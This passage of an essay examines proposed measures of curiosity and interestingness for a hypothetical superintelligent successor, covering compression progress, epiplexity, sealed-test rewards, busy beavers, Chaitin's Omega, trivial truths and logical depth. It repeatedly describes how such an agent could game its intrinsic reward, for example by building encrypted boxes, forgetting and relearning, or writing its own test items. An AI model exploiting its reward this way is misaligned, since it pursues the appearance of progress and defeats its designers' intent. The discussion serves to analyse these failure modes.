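Accepting the reply also means giving up the claim that the hope depends on. If understanding is valuable and opening the millionth box is not, then the value lies in something other than the number of bits saved. The theory sounds plausible because saving bits and producing something valuable usually go together in ordinary science and art. But a successor that wanted to save bits for its own sake would not be malfunctioning when it built the boxes, because they would give it exactly what it wanted.

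### Would an ideal compressor be immune?

An ideal compressor would always use the shortest program that produces the data. It would represent the terabyte as encrypted zeros from the start, so seeing the key would produce no compression progress.

Looks explains how this could work. If running time doesn't count, a short program can try every possible seed, find the one whose output matches the beginning of the data, and use it to generate the rest. The agent then has to store only the beginning, so learning the seed saves no space.

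Schmidhuber also suggests a compromise that measures a compressor by its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Halving the running time then counts the same as shortening the compressor by one bit. In Looks's example, learning the seed now saves only about log₂ *n* bits. For the terabyte box, trying every key takes about 2²⁶⁴ steps (2²⁵⁶ keys, with a few hundred steps for each), while producing the terabyte from a known key takes about 2⁴³. The agent therefore saves roughly 220 bits by learning the key, instead of 8 trillion.

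No physical agent can run a compressor that takes 2²⁶⁴ steps, or even check that it works. Schmidhuber's theory is about agents with limited computing time, and he notes that in practice the compressor has to keep up with new data using a fixed amount of computation per second. Looks points out that the objection still holds for these agents.

Ideal compression would also remove the theory's appeal. An ideal compressor always has the shortest description of what it has seen, so more thinking can't shorten it. It could never study a table of numbers for a week and then suddenly see the formula behind it.

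Looks's own remedy is to weight progress by the importance of the data. Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, while books and images of human faces would get more. This would remove the reward for the encrypted boxes, but only because someone had decided in advance what was worth understanding. If a successor with these weights cared about books and faces, it would be because of the weights someone chose rather than its curiosity.

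Compression progress may not even lead to thorough exploration. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) compare policies by whether the evidence one collects could substitute for the evidence another would have collected. They describe a world with two buttons in which an agent can earn the maximum total compression progress and still miss available evidence. This result assumes that the language for describing data is fixed before anyone chooses the set of possible worlds. They leave open what happens if the compressor is given that set from the start.

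### Rewarding structure instead of saved bits

Another option is to reward the agent for the structure it learns, regardless of how many bits that saves. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this structure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They developed it for choosing data to train AI models, but it could also define what is worth a curious agent's time.

Their measure starts from an observer with a fixed amount of computing time. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that time, and pick the one that minimizes

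length of the program + average surprise of the data under the program

The *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") is the length of this best program in bits, and it measures how much structure the observer can extract. The surprise that remains is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much of the data looks random to the observer.

Static has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can express "every picture is equally likely." A repeated pattern has little of either. Photographs of animals contain a lot of structure for an observer to learn, such as how the parts of an animal fit together, and shuffling the pixels destroys that structure.

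Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data are like static in this respect. Suppose that a good generator stretches a short random key into *n* bits, and that the observer's computing time grows no faster than some power of the key's length. Then

*n* − 2 − *nε* < time-bounded entropy ≤ *n* + *c*

epiplexity ≤ *c* + *nε*

Here *c* is a constant and *ε* is the largest advantage any such observer can have in distinguishing the output from true randomness. As the key gets longer, *ε* becomes negligible. The terabyte in the box would therefore count as almost 8 trillion bits of randomness with hardly any structure.

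Revealing the key adds little. The agent might learn 50,000 bits of structure from the first box by working out how the cipher operates, but each later key is only 256 more random digits. An agent that sought epiplexity would stop after opening one or two boxes.

A successor that sought epiplexity might well move on from encrypted boxes to something better. Finzi and colleagues show that computation can create structure for a bounded observer even when the rules are very simple. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and this produces shapes that travel, collide and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing time could just run the rules, but a bounded observer does better by learning what kinds of shapes there are and how they behave. Similarly, the AI system AlphaZero was given only the rules of a game and a learning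 method, with no human data, and it ended up as a large network with superhuman skill. The successor would have a reason to create and study worlds like these, and a future full of them is much closer to what we hope for than a galaxy of encrypted boxes.

It is easier to get a misleading value from the practical estimates of epiplexity than from its exact definition. The simpler estimate comes from training a neural network on the data. The network's prediction error falls during training, and the area between the error curve and its final level roughly measures how much structure the network has learned.

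But a telephone book would score high on this test. If a network sees the same million names and numbers repeatedly, its error falls slowly as it memorizes them, so the area is large even though the numbers are arbitrary. The exact definition can avoid this, because a short program that fills in the book as it reads can give just as short a description overall. But an agent guided by the estimate could keep writing new telephone books. Alexander's trillion fingers would work equally well if the agent had to keep recognizing each one.

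Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. It measures how much there is to learn and was not meant to determine whether that is worth learning.

### Testing on data the agent did not choose

The agent could instead take a test on data it cannot choose. If what it learned is reusable, its score should improve. Unlocking a terabyte of zeros should not affect the score.

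Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out the mathematics of such a test. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop measuring what it stood for once people optimize it. The reward at each step is the agent's average surprise on the test data before learning, minus its average surprise afterwards. When these rewards are added up, everything cancels except the two ends:

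total reward = surprise at the start − surprise at the end

So the agent's total reward can never exceed its true improvement. If the test is a finite sample of questions, though, the total can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between test score and true performance for any model the agent might become. This bound holds however long the agent keeps learning.

The reward has to be negative when the agent gets worse. Otherwise the agent could keep forgetting and relearning the same thing, collecting a reward each time. When Mittal and Gupta removed the penalty in an experiment, the total reward exceeded the real improvement in all 20 runs.

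In Mittal and Gupta's main experiment, a program chose what a model would train on from 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of noise. When rewarded for progress on the sealed test, the program spent 22% of the training on noise, compared with 50% when rewarded for prediction error. The model's final accuracy was 38.7% with the progress reward and 33.8% with the prediction-error reward. Choosing at random gave 37.6%, so most of the improvement came from not rewarding prediction error. In a separate test, they scored progress on the agent's own stream of data, which is closer to what Schmidhuber proposed. This overstated the real progress by a factor of about 40.

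A sealed test would make encrypted boxes worthless to a successor, but it would also limit the successor's curiosity. Once its surprise on the fixed test reached the minimum, it would get no more reward. It would then be like the agent in *AIXIjs* that found the dispenser and wandered at random. If it could keep writing new test questions, it could go on getting reward forever, but it could then fill the test with encrypted boxes.

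The test also has to stay secret from the model. In one of the experiments, a model trained directly on a small test of 24 examples. Its surprise on that test fell by 2.39, while its surprise on fresh examples rose by 1.50. Keeping a test secret from a superintelligence for billions of years would be difficult. If it did stay secret, a test full of biology, history and music could produce a successor interested in those subjects, but the examiner would have chosen them, as with Looks's weights.

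### Expecting more to come

Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a measure that works in advance. They observe that people often call something interesting because they feel it holds further secrets, so they define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort.

A graph can plot the length of the shortest description an agent has found for some data against the effort it has spent. The line stays flat for long stretches and drops when the agent finds a shorter description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask what we can infer from the line so far about the chance of another drop.

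They find that the chance of another drop depends mostly on the time since the last one. Under two of their three sets of assumptions, that chance is about 2⁻ˢ, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data, where *s* is the length of the current flat stretch. The number and size of earlier drops hardly matter.

The length *s* is measured in bits rather than hours. If the last discovery used a model of 100 bits, and the agent has since considered all models of up to 110 bits without success, then *s* is 10 and the chance of further progress is about one in a thousand, ignoring the correction. If the agent has reached 120 bits without success, the chance is about one in a million.

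The assumptions concern where the data come from. Under the *length prior*, the data are like random typing. Under the *algorithmic prior*, the random typing produces a program, and the data are the program's output. Hidden order is more common in the second case, so the agent has more reason to keep looking. Suppose the agent's best description is still 100 bits longer than the largest models it has tried. Its next discovery, if there is one, would save about 2 bits on average under the length prior and about 50 under the algorithmic prior. Discoveries are also more likely under the algorithmic prior, which makes the expected progress about 2,500 times greater overall. The third assumption, the *speed prior*, also makes slow programs less likely, so the agent can expect almost no further progress because it would probably have found any regularity already.

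The theory converts these bits into running times using the *busy beaver function*, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore looked for the same pattern in three small systems.

- 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end (about 120 million programs)
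- Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbors (about 34 million)
- Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions, of which they used seven (about 2.3 billion)

They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. Where several programs gave the same output, they could see how much shorter the description became with more running time. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the description last got shorter, the less it shortened afterwards. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no programs finish very quickly.

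This suggests a sensible rule for a curious agent: keep working on whatever has recently led to progress. An agent following this rule would soon give up on static, or on a code it had no hope of breaking, but it would keep opening boxes, because each one it opens brings enormous progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that an experienced agent can adjust its expectations to the kind of object it is looking at. Every box this agent has opened has been worth 8 trillion bits, so it would expect as much from the next one.

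They also say the most interesting case is a new object that lets the agent find a shorter description of what it already knew. A good scientific theory does this, but a decryption key does it even better, since 256 new bits shorten the agent's existing record by a terabyte.

Another of their suggestions might help more. In living things or the weather, each discovery seems to uncover new puzzles at another level, so a long history of progress may be a good sign that more will follow. Defining a prior that favors such things is still an open problem. An agent that preferred a long series of discoveries to a single large one would lose interest in the simple box. But it could build a box of encrypted zeros with many keys, the first of which unlocks half the data, the second a quarter, and so on. Its progress in decrypting the zeros would then look like the history of a successful science.

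## Digits, sums and theorems: new truths without end

Ordinary arithmetic contains infinitely many truths, so an agent can keep finding new ones without needing encrypted boxes. Most people have never learned, for instance, that 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* gives this product as an example of what might be left to discover if the deep insights ever ran out. A curious successor could conceivably spend the rest of time on such truths.

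### Digits and products

Suppose an agent sees the decimal digits of pi one at a time, without being told what they are. All ten digits turn up about equally often, so an agent that only counts them can do no better than give each one a probability of one tenth. Every digit then brings about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of surprise, however long the agent watches. An agent that knows a formula for pi can calculate each digit before it appears and is never surprised.

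The table shows roughly how many bits three agents would get from two million digits, ignoring the space that the formula takes up.

| Agent | Surprise, first million | Compression progress, first million | Surprise, second million | Compression progress, second million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the formula | 3.3 million | 0 | 3.3 million | 0 |
| Finds it after a million digits | 3.3 million | 3.3 million | 0 | 0 |
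| Knows it from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise could therefore watch the digits of pi forever. It would even have a reason to avoid learning the formula, because the digits would then stop surprising it. Rewarding the agent for seeing rare things fails in the same way, since there are 10²⁰ possible runs of 20 digits and it would hardly ever see one twice.

Compression progress does much better. The agent gets one large reward when it recognizes pi and nothing more from pi's digits afterwards. To earn more, it has to move on to another number, such as the square root of 2, and see many of its digits before working out where they came from. The digits of each such number look random without the rule that generates them, but a good mathematician might guess that rule.

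With information gain, the result again depends on what the agent has beliefs about. If its only question is how often each digit occurs, the first million digits of pi give it about 70 bits and the rest almost nothing. If it also has beliefs about each individual digit, every new digit it works out gives it the full 3.3 bits, even if it already knows the formula. Such an agent could go on calculating long after more digits stopped being useful, since forty are enough to work out the circumference of the observable universe from its diameter to within the width of an atom.

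Products are similar, except that a beginner has more to discover. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so a quarter of the products of two random whole numbers are odd. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. But once the agent has learned long multiplication, it learns nothing more about how multiplication works by calculating further products. An agent that just wanted answers would not run out, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁹⁹ different pairs of 100-digit numbers.

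### A machine that lists every theorem

A machine can turn out theorems as mindlessly as digits, even though proving theorems seems like a better way to spend eternity. A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and its theorems are all the statements that the rules can produce. The usual system for mathematics is ZFC, whose axioms are about sets. Since the rules are mechanical, a computer can check whether any string of symbols is a valid proof. A short program can therefore go through all possible strings in order of length and print the last line of each valid proof. Given enough time, it will print every theorem that anyone could prove from those axioms.

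By Kolmogorov's measure, this endless list contains no more information than the axioms, the rules and a few lines of code. Serendip Studio's *Gregory Chaitin*, a set of notes on the mathematician, compares the way axioms compress theorems to the way a scientific theory compresses observations.

An ideal reasoner with unlimited thinking time would learn nothing from the list. Each theorem follows from the axioms, so the reasoner would already give it a probability of 1, and reading it would provide log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A bounded reasoner can accept every axiom and still not know whether a conjecture follows from them. If it gives the conjecture even odds, a proof provides one bit and may also change the reasoner's views on many related questions.

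Most of the list is padding, however. If *T* is a theorem, then so is "*T* or *X*" for any statement *X*. For example, "0 = 0 or 7 is even" is a theorem. Every statement, true or false, therefore yields a theorem only a few symbols longer. An agent that noticed this pattern could predict all of these theorems and would soon get bored.

The agent could not predict all the other theorems on the list. Some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, and no formula that a computer can evaluate gives a limit on how long. If one did, a computer could find out whether any given statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no fixed method can do this for systems that include ordinary arithmetic.

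Some parts of mathematics offer more compression progress than others. For example, a table could record whether each of the 78,497 odd primes below a million is the sum of two square numbers, as 13 is (4 + 9) and 7 is not. About half of them are, so the table would take up roughly 78,000 bits. Once someone notices that these are exactly the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one line can replace the table. Pierre de Fermat stated this rule in 1640, and Leonhard Euler proved it about a century later.

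The agent gets the entire reward for noticing the rule. The proof doesn't make the table any shorter, and an agent that had checked 78,000 cases would already be almost certain of the rule, so it would also gain very little information from the proof. An agent with one of these drives would eagerly look for patterns, but it would have little reason to prove them unless the proofs helped it find more. This is odd, because these measures are supposed to explain why people do mathematics.

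### Busy beavers

Suppose we change the theorem-listing program so that it stops as soon as it prints a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It then stops if the axioms are inconsistent and runs forever if they are consistent. Many mathematical problems can be restated in this way as the question of whether some program ever stops, or *halts*.

Turing used a very simple kind of computer to prove that no general method can always tell whether a program will halt. A *Turing machine* has a long tape of squares, each marked 0 or 1, and a small number of internal states. At each step it reads one square, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. The *n*th *Busy Beaver number*, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could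 find out whether any *n*-state machine halts from that starting tape by running it for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870, the first new value in over 40 years. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and a computer checked the whole proof.

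Nobody knows the sixth value of the Busy Beaver function. Aaronson says in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the function jumps from the millions at 5 to beyond anything in observable reality at 6. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), a lower limit from 2022 already had more digits than the universe has atoms. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the current lower limit, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025. It is a tower of powers (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). The height of that tower is a second such tower, and the height of the second is a third, which is about eight tens high.

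Finding the exact value requires settling every six-state machine. On October 30, 2026, 608 remained, counting equivalent machines once, down from 964 in early September. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin for people who search for busy beavers, credits AI solvers with much of that month's progress.

At least one of the remaining machines, called Antihydra, looks very hard. It starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, the machine will almost certainly never halt, but nobody has proved it.

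For some larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, cannot settle whether the machine ever halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a Twitter user claimed in September 2026 to have used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to find such a machine with 256 states. A computer-checkable version of the proof was still in progress. If the claim is right, ZFC cannot establish the value of BB(256), because anyone who knew that value could run the machine for that many steps and learn whether it ever halts.

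The hunt so far has been partly dull and partly rich. Of the machines that came off the list in late September, 31 were counters that behaved much alike, and settling the last of them was presumably dull. But the hunt has also led to new mathematics. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, quotes a report that in November somebody used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative theory of sets, is inconsistent. The argument included a new result about how New Foundations relates to a similar theory. People also enjoy the hunt enough to invent others like it, and the September bulletin includes busy beaver contests for register machines, tag systems and a game about eating pebbles.

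### Omega

Chaitin found a way to pack the answers to halting questions into a single number, which he called Omega. Imagine feeding a computer random bits, one coin flip at a time, until it has a complete program, and then letting the program run. Omega is the probability that the program halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

The sum is over every program *p* that halts. No program can be the beginning of a longer one, because the computer must be able to detect where each program ends. The value depends on the programming language, but all versions have the same strange properties.

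With the first *n* bits of Omega, we could determine which programs up to *n* bits long halt. For example, if Omega begins 0.101 in binary, it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. We can run all programs at once, a few steps of each in turn, and keep a total. Whenever a program halts, we add its share, which is 1/8 for a 3-bit program and more for a shorter one. The total rises toward Omega and eventually passes 5/8. Any program of 3 bits or fewer still running at that point will never halt, because its share would bring the total to at least 6/8, which is above Omega.

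The same method works for any *n*. There are more programs of up to 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe, and if we knew Omega's first 300 bits, which fit in a line or two of text, we could in principle work out whether each of those programs halts.

Omega's bits are also all new, in the sense that no short program can produce them. *On Random and Hard-to-Describe Numbers* (Bennett, 2007) starts with a puzzle that helps explain why. The number 1,101,121 appears to be "the 1st number not nameable in under ten words", but that phrase names it in nine words.

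A similar contradiction would arise if a program much shorter than *n* bits could output the first *n* bits of Omega. With a few extra lines of code, it could find every program of up to *n* bits that halts, collect their outputs, and print the first string missing from the collection. The extended program would still be shorter than *n* bits, but no program of *n* bits or fewer can print that string. The shortest program for the first *n* bits of Omega must therefore be about *n* bits long.

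This applies to theorems too. A formal system whose axioms take up *N* bits can establish at most *N* bits of Omega, plus a constant. An ideal reasoner working from fixed axioms would know every digit of pi and every theorem, but only finitely many bits of Omega, no matter how long it thought. Calude, Dinneen and Shu calculated the first 64 bits of one version of Omega, using Java programs and mathematical proof. But they first had to work out which programs of up to 84 bits halt, so they learned nothing from Omega that they didn't already know.

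Bennett wrote that Omega packs enormous wisdom into a tiny space, but that the wisdom is useless because it is universal. The only known way to get one answer out is to run a calculation that also settles every other question of the same length, and the time this takes grows about as fast as the Busy Beaver numbers. *Hard-to-describe numbers* (2002) quotes him as saying that anyone who wanted to know Omega in detail would have to "accept its uncomputable digit sequence" on faith, like a sacred text.

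Bennett also pointed out that Omega's first digits might already exist somewhere by chance, for example in the pattern of boulders left by an avalanche. Nobody who found them could be sure what they were. If the digits were too low, the running total would eventually go far enough past them to show the mistake, but if they were too high, the total would never reach them and the finder would keep waiting.

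An agent reading the true bits of Omega would therefore have the same experience as one watching coin flips, with endless surprise and no compression progress. Omega's bits are as dull as a list can be, even though they are the most concentrated source of mathematical answers anyone has described.

Working out Omega's bits might be more interesting than reading them. *Complex Novelty* treats busy beavers as suggestive evidence that learnable insights never run out, since no finite summary covers all busy beavers. But no finite summary covers an endless series of coin flips either. An insight usually explains many things at once, and Omega's bits are irreducible because no idea explains many of them at once. Once a reasoner reached the limit of what its axioms can prove about Omega, it could learn more only by adopting new axioms, and in the worst case each new axiom would just be the next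 bit. Antihydra is a much better prospect because it may have a proof that would teach mathematicians something about other problems.

### Counting sand

Philosophers have their own version of this problem. Many hold that inquiry aims at truth and that more truth is better than less. William Alston observed that, on this view, we could hardly do better than to memorize telephone directories. Dennis Whitcomb's example is the number of grains of sand on the nearest beach. Michael DePaul compares a well-established scientific theory, together with all the evidence for it, with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and one's own stream of consciousness. The first set seems better. Philosophers usually conclude that inquiry aims at important truths, not just at truth.

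Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, thinks this is a bad argument because it relies on the assumption that every true sentence contains the same amount of truth. He sees no reason to believe that, and thinks sentences vary too much for counting them to be a good measure of truth. It is better to know that Affan has a daughter and a son than to know only that Affan has a daughter, because the first sentence contains more truth, not because it is more important. This may also be why we would rather know how stars form than how far apart two grains of sand are.

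This would dissolve the problem if trivial truths did contain less truth, but Treanor shows only that nobody has established that the amounts are equal. Treanor's later paper, *Truth and Epistemic Value*, argues that "more truth" cannot mean a greater number of truths. The *Encyclopedia Britannica* contains more truth than a tourist pamphlet about a Scottish castle, so the pamphlet must leave out more truth than the encyclopedia does. But each leaves out infinitely many truths, most plausibly the same infinity of them, so counting can't show the difference. Treanor does not offer another measure.

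Measures of information fill the gap quite well for sums and digits, but not for sand. Someone who knows what pi is already has, in compressed form, everything its digits could add, which might be why the digits seem trivial. But the distance between two grains on a beach a kilometer long, to the nearest billionth of a millimeter, takes about 50 bits to record, and no theory will make that record much shorter. Measured in bits, a few dozen such distances would contain more information than a short statement of how stars form.

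We could instead measure a truth by how many other questions it helps to answer. Treanor quotes the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's similar remark that a single proposition can contain a whole body of information in compressed form. The theory of star formation would then score much higher than the fact about the sand. But a few hundred bits of Omega would score far higher than either, and nobody could use or even recognize them.

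Treanor's view also faces a difficulty that matters little for people but a great deal for a successor with a galaxy's resources. If a law of nature contains a million times as much truth as the position of one grain of sand, then the positions of a million grains contain as much truth as the law. There may be only a few fundamental laws to find, but sand is plentiful and a civilization could make more. To avoid the conclusion that the successor should record the positions of sand grains, Treanor would need to deny that small amounts of truth add up to large ones.

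If his approach could be made to work, though, it would apply to every inquirer, human or not. An AI that wanted truth and spent its time on telephone numbers would be failing by its own standard, and we could tell it so. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also holds that someone can value truth fundamentally without valuing trivial truths as much as others. But to criticize a particular successor on these grounds, we would need to know which truths contain more, and nobody can yet say.

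Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, gives a very different answer in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He compares science to making maps. A map of the London Underground leaves out almost everything about London and gets the distances wrong, but it works well for people who want to catch a train. Which map is best depends on who is using it and what for. Kitcher argues that a truth is likewise significant because it answers questions people have, whether for practical reasons or out of natural curiosity. This explains why telephone numbers are usually trivial, but one can matter more than astronomy to someone who urgently needs to make a call.

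One objection is that this makes significance depend on fashion. If everyone took up counting sand tomorrow, the number of grains on the nearest beach would become an important truth. Kitcher replies partly that the interests that count are those people would have after learning about one another's needs and about what research could achieve. But a well-informed public might still want to count sand. Another objection is that significance comes before interest. People seem to be curious about how stars form because the answer explains so much, and it would explain just as much if nobody were curious about it. A defender of Kitcher can answer that wanting explanations is itself a human interest, one so widespread that we mistake the significance it creates for something independent of us.

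A successor might not share that interest. On Kitcher's view, it would then have its own significant truths, and the ten-trillionth digit of pi could be one of them. Humans and the successor could each say they had no use for the other's science, but neither could say that the other had missed the important part.

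## Narrow games and what counts as the same thing again

Digits and sums are dull partly because there is so little to learn from them. A harder case is a pursuit that offers real lessons, but only within one small domain, such as endless variants of a single puzzle or the endings of chess games. An extreme example is Peer, a software copy of a human in Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994), who makes table legs in a simulated world. He has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

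Peer is neither stupid nor unhappy. In the passage *Complex Novelty* quotes, he has already written over 300 comic operas, proved new results in group theory and spent 67 years studying the human brain. His "exoself", a program that manages his mind, gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each vocation absorbs him completely while it lasts. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying, and isn't sure he could bring himself to try if this were all the future held.

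### What the next table leg teaches

Yudkowsky replies to Egan that an activity is new only if it teaches you an insight you didn't already have. He might carve one table leg if he could learn something non-obvious from it, but carving the 162,329th would teach him nothing new.

A Rubik's Cube is much better at first. Someone new to such puzzles can learn that a sequence of moves can act as a single tool, swapping a few pieces and leaving the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. Yudkowsky worked for months on a cube that turned out to be unsolvable because someone had taken it apart and reassembled it wrongly. A second scrambled cube may still be fun, but it won't be the same shock. A bigger cube adds a little, and Yudkowsky doubts he would learn anything as fundamental even from a four-dimensional one.

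Learning therefore leaves fewer things to learn, and a smarter mind runs out of them faster. But it can also take on problems that were out of reach before. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore us, but probably no chimpanzee could understand a Rubik's Cube. Yudkowsky expects the number of worthwhile problems to grow so quickly with the size of a mind that anyone who kept getting smarter would have to leave most of the problems at each level unexplored.

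Diminishing returns also give a curious agent a reason to leave a narrow domain. Suppose the second variant of a puzzle teaches half as much as the original, the third a third as much, and so on. The total never stops growing, but after a million variants it is only about 14.4 times what the original taught. Fifteen unfamiliar kinds of puzzle would teach more. An agent that wanted insight would try those first if it could find them.

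One commenter on *Complex Novelty* doubted that the universe holds enough natural problems for everybody, and did not see how solving "the n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" was any better than making another table leg. Another commenter defended making table legs, arguing that a carver with a complete theory of them might find something crawling in the 89,402nd and have to rethink everything.

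Solving a mathematical problem seems better than carving a table leg if the solution helps with other problems. But a carver who studies the grain of each piece of wood also learns things that help with the next. To say that the carver keeps learning the same lesson while the mathematician learns new ones, we need a way to tell when two lessons are the same.

### Six months of tic-tac-toe

A *standard of sameness* is the rule an observer uses to count two things as the same, and so to count the second as not new. Suppose someone plays every possible game of tic-tac-toe once, stopping each game when a player gets three in a row or the board is full. Playing all 255,168 games at one a minute, without sleep, would take about six months.

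| Two games are the same if they have | New games | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| the same moves in the same order | 255,168 | 0 |
| the same moves, after turning or flipping the board | 31,896 | 223,272 |
| the same final board, after turning or flipping it | 138 | 255,030 |
| the same result (X wins, O wins or a draw) | 3 | 255,165 |
| the same rules | 1 | 255,167 |

An observer using the strictest rule for what counts as the same would say the player never repeats anything in six months, while an observer using the loosest rule would say the player does nothing new after the first minute. Most children would probably agree with the second observer, since they give up tic-tac-toe soon after noticing that careful players always draw.

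Every measure of novelty needs a rule for what counts as the same thing again. For a visit count, the rule determines which visits are counted together. For surprise, it depends on whether the agent is predicting the exact moves or only the winner. For information gain, it depends on the choice of hypotheses, which is why an agent with separate beliefs about each finger always had another finger to learn about.

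Compression progress also depends on what goes into the data, even though a compressor has to reproduce that data exactly. If Peer records only the length and shape of each leg, he can soon compress the record to almost nothing, but he might keep finding small regularities for centuries if he records the grain of the wood under a microscope.

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), a later essay by Yudkowsky, applies this to aliens. If the pixels in a level of Super Mario Brothers changed shade slightly, people would not count it as a new level. Aliens with a finer standard of novelty might, and most of their civilization would then look repetitive to us. Aliens with a coarser standard might watch one day in the life of one human and never bother with the rest of us. They would seem chaotic to us because they would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

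Greater intelligence doesn't obviously make the standard for what counts as the same thing finer or coarser. A chess master notices differences between positions that look alike to a beginner, but also recognizes the same plan in positions that look different. A successor could do both far more. It might find each of a million table legs distinct, or it might decide after reading a few hundred human novels that they were all essentially the same.

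A mind that understood itself well might run out of novelty. *In Praise of Boredom* imagines a conscious chess computer that is content because every game brings new opponents and new positions. Then it gains access to its own program and watches the same code evaluate positions, sort the moves and pick the best one, again and again. Yudkowsky has a small fear that something similar would happen to anyone who fully understood intelligence, since every problem would then be just another use of intelligence.

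Yudkowsky's remedy is to exempt some things from boredom. Nobody should get bored with breathing, which makes everything else possible, or with changing their beliefs to fit the evidence, which leaves room for an immense variety of thoughts. Novelty matters at the levels between these two. This describes a sensible human life quite well, but, as he acknowledges, it is a human value. A mind could put its exemptions elsewhere without making any mistake in reasoning.

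Communication may push observers towards some agreement. In a discussion printed with a paper by Bennett in *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Wojciech Zurek accepts that observers choose how coarsely to describe the world, so entropy depends on the observer. He adds that observers who can communicate easily will agree about which coarse descriptions are simple. A successor that had grown up talking to humans might therefore agree with us about which descriptions are simple, but it could still disagree about whether anything they leave out is worth noticing.

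### Logical depth

Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure called *logical depth* that might help us tell a rich domain from a poor one without relying on anyone's taste. It counts the work that goes into an object, measured as the computing time needed to produce it from its shortest, or nearly shortest, description. Kolmogorov complexity won't work for this purpose, because random noise has the most.

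The idea comes from the way scientists choose between explanations. The shortest program that outputs an object is the most plausible account of where the object came from, so the program's running time indicates how long and eventful its history probably was. The exact definition has two parts, which Bennett explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012):

An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps can be compressed by at least *s* bits.

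Each of those *s* bits is an ad hoc assumption. If *s* is 20, anyone who claims the object arose quickly is relying on roughly a one-in-a-million coincidence.

Coin flips are shallow, because their shortest description is a list of the flips, and a computer can print a list quickly. A perfect crystal is shallow as well, since a short program can repeat one pattern. But a living cell carries evidence of billions of years of evolution in its DNA, and any quick way of producing it would need a great many lucky assumptions. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) calls life presumably the prime example of depth. ("Presumably" is necessary, because no algorithm can calculate depth in general.)

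Depth can be very different from age. Bennett says that an old rock may be shallow, because a computer could quickly reproduce its long but uneventful past, whereas a fossil is deep. He also gave the example of a beer-can pull-tab he had found on the ground. The tab is worthless, but it is so unlikely to exist without a civilization that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced it.

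Bennett proved a "slow growth law", which says that a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. A flask of sterile broth will not suddenly fill with bacteria. If one bacterium is added, the flask soon fills, but the full flask is barely deeper than that bacterium was, because copying adds almost no depth. This helps the optimist a little, because a successor that wanted depth would gain almost nothing by covering the galaxy with copies of one thing.

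*Sophistication* is another measure of structure. It uses a two-part description of an object: a model that specifies a set of similar objects, and a number that picks out this one. Sophistication is the length of the shortest model that keeps the whole description as short as possible. For a million coin flips, the model is tiny ("any string of a million digits") and almost all the bits go into the number. For a crystal, both parts are short. A useful model of a cell has to include how cells work, and the number covers what Bennett calls frozen accidents, where evolution could just as well have gone another way.

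| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | High | Low | Low |
| Perfect crystal | Low | Low | Low |
| Living cell | In between | High | High, if computing time is limited |
| Second million digits of pi | Low | Perhaps high | Low |

The condition in the cell's row matters because the strict definition of sophistication allows unlimited computing time. Bennett imagines an Earth whose chance events all came from a short pseudorandom program. Its animals would be about as deep as ours, but they would have very little Kolmogorov complexity because the program could reproduce them exactly. They would also have very little sophistication, since the model can't be longer than the whole description, so the strict definition would rank them with the crystal. Epiplexity avoids this because Finzi and colleagues defined it for an observer with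 limited time.

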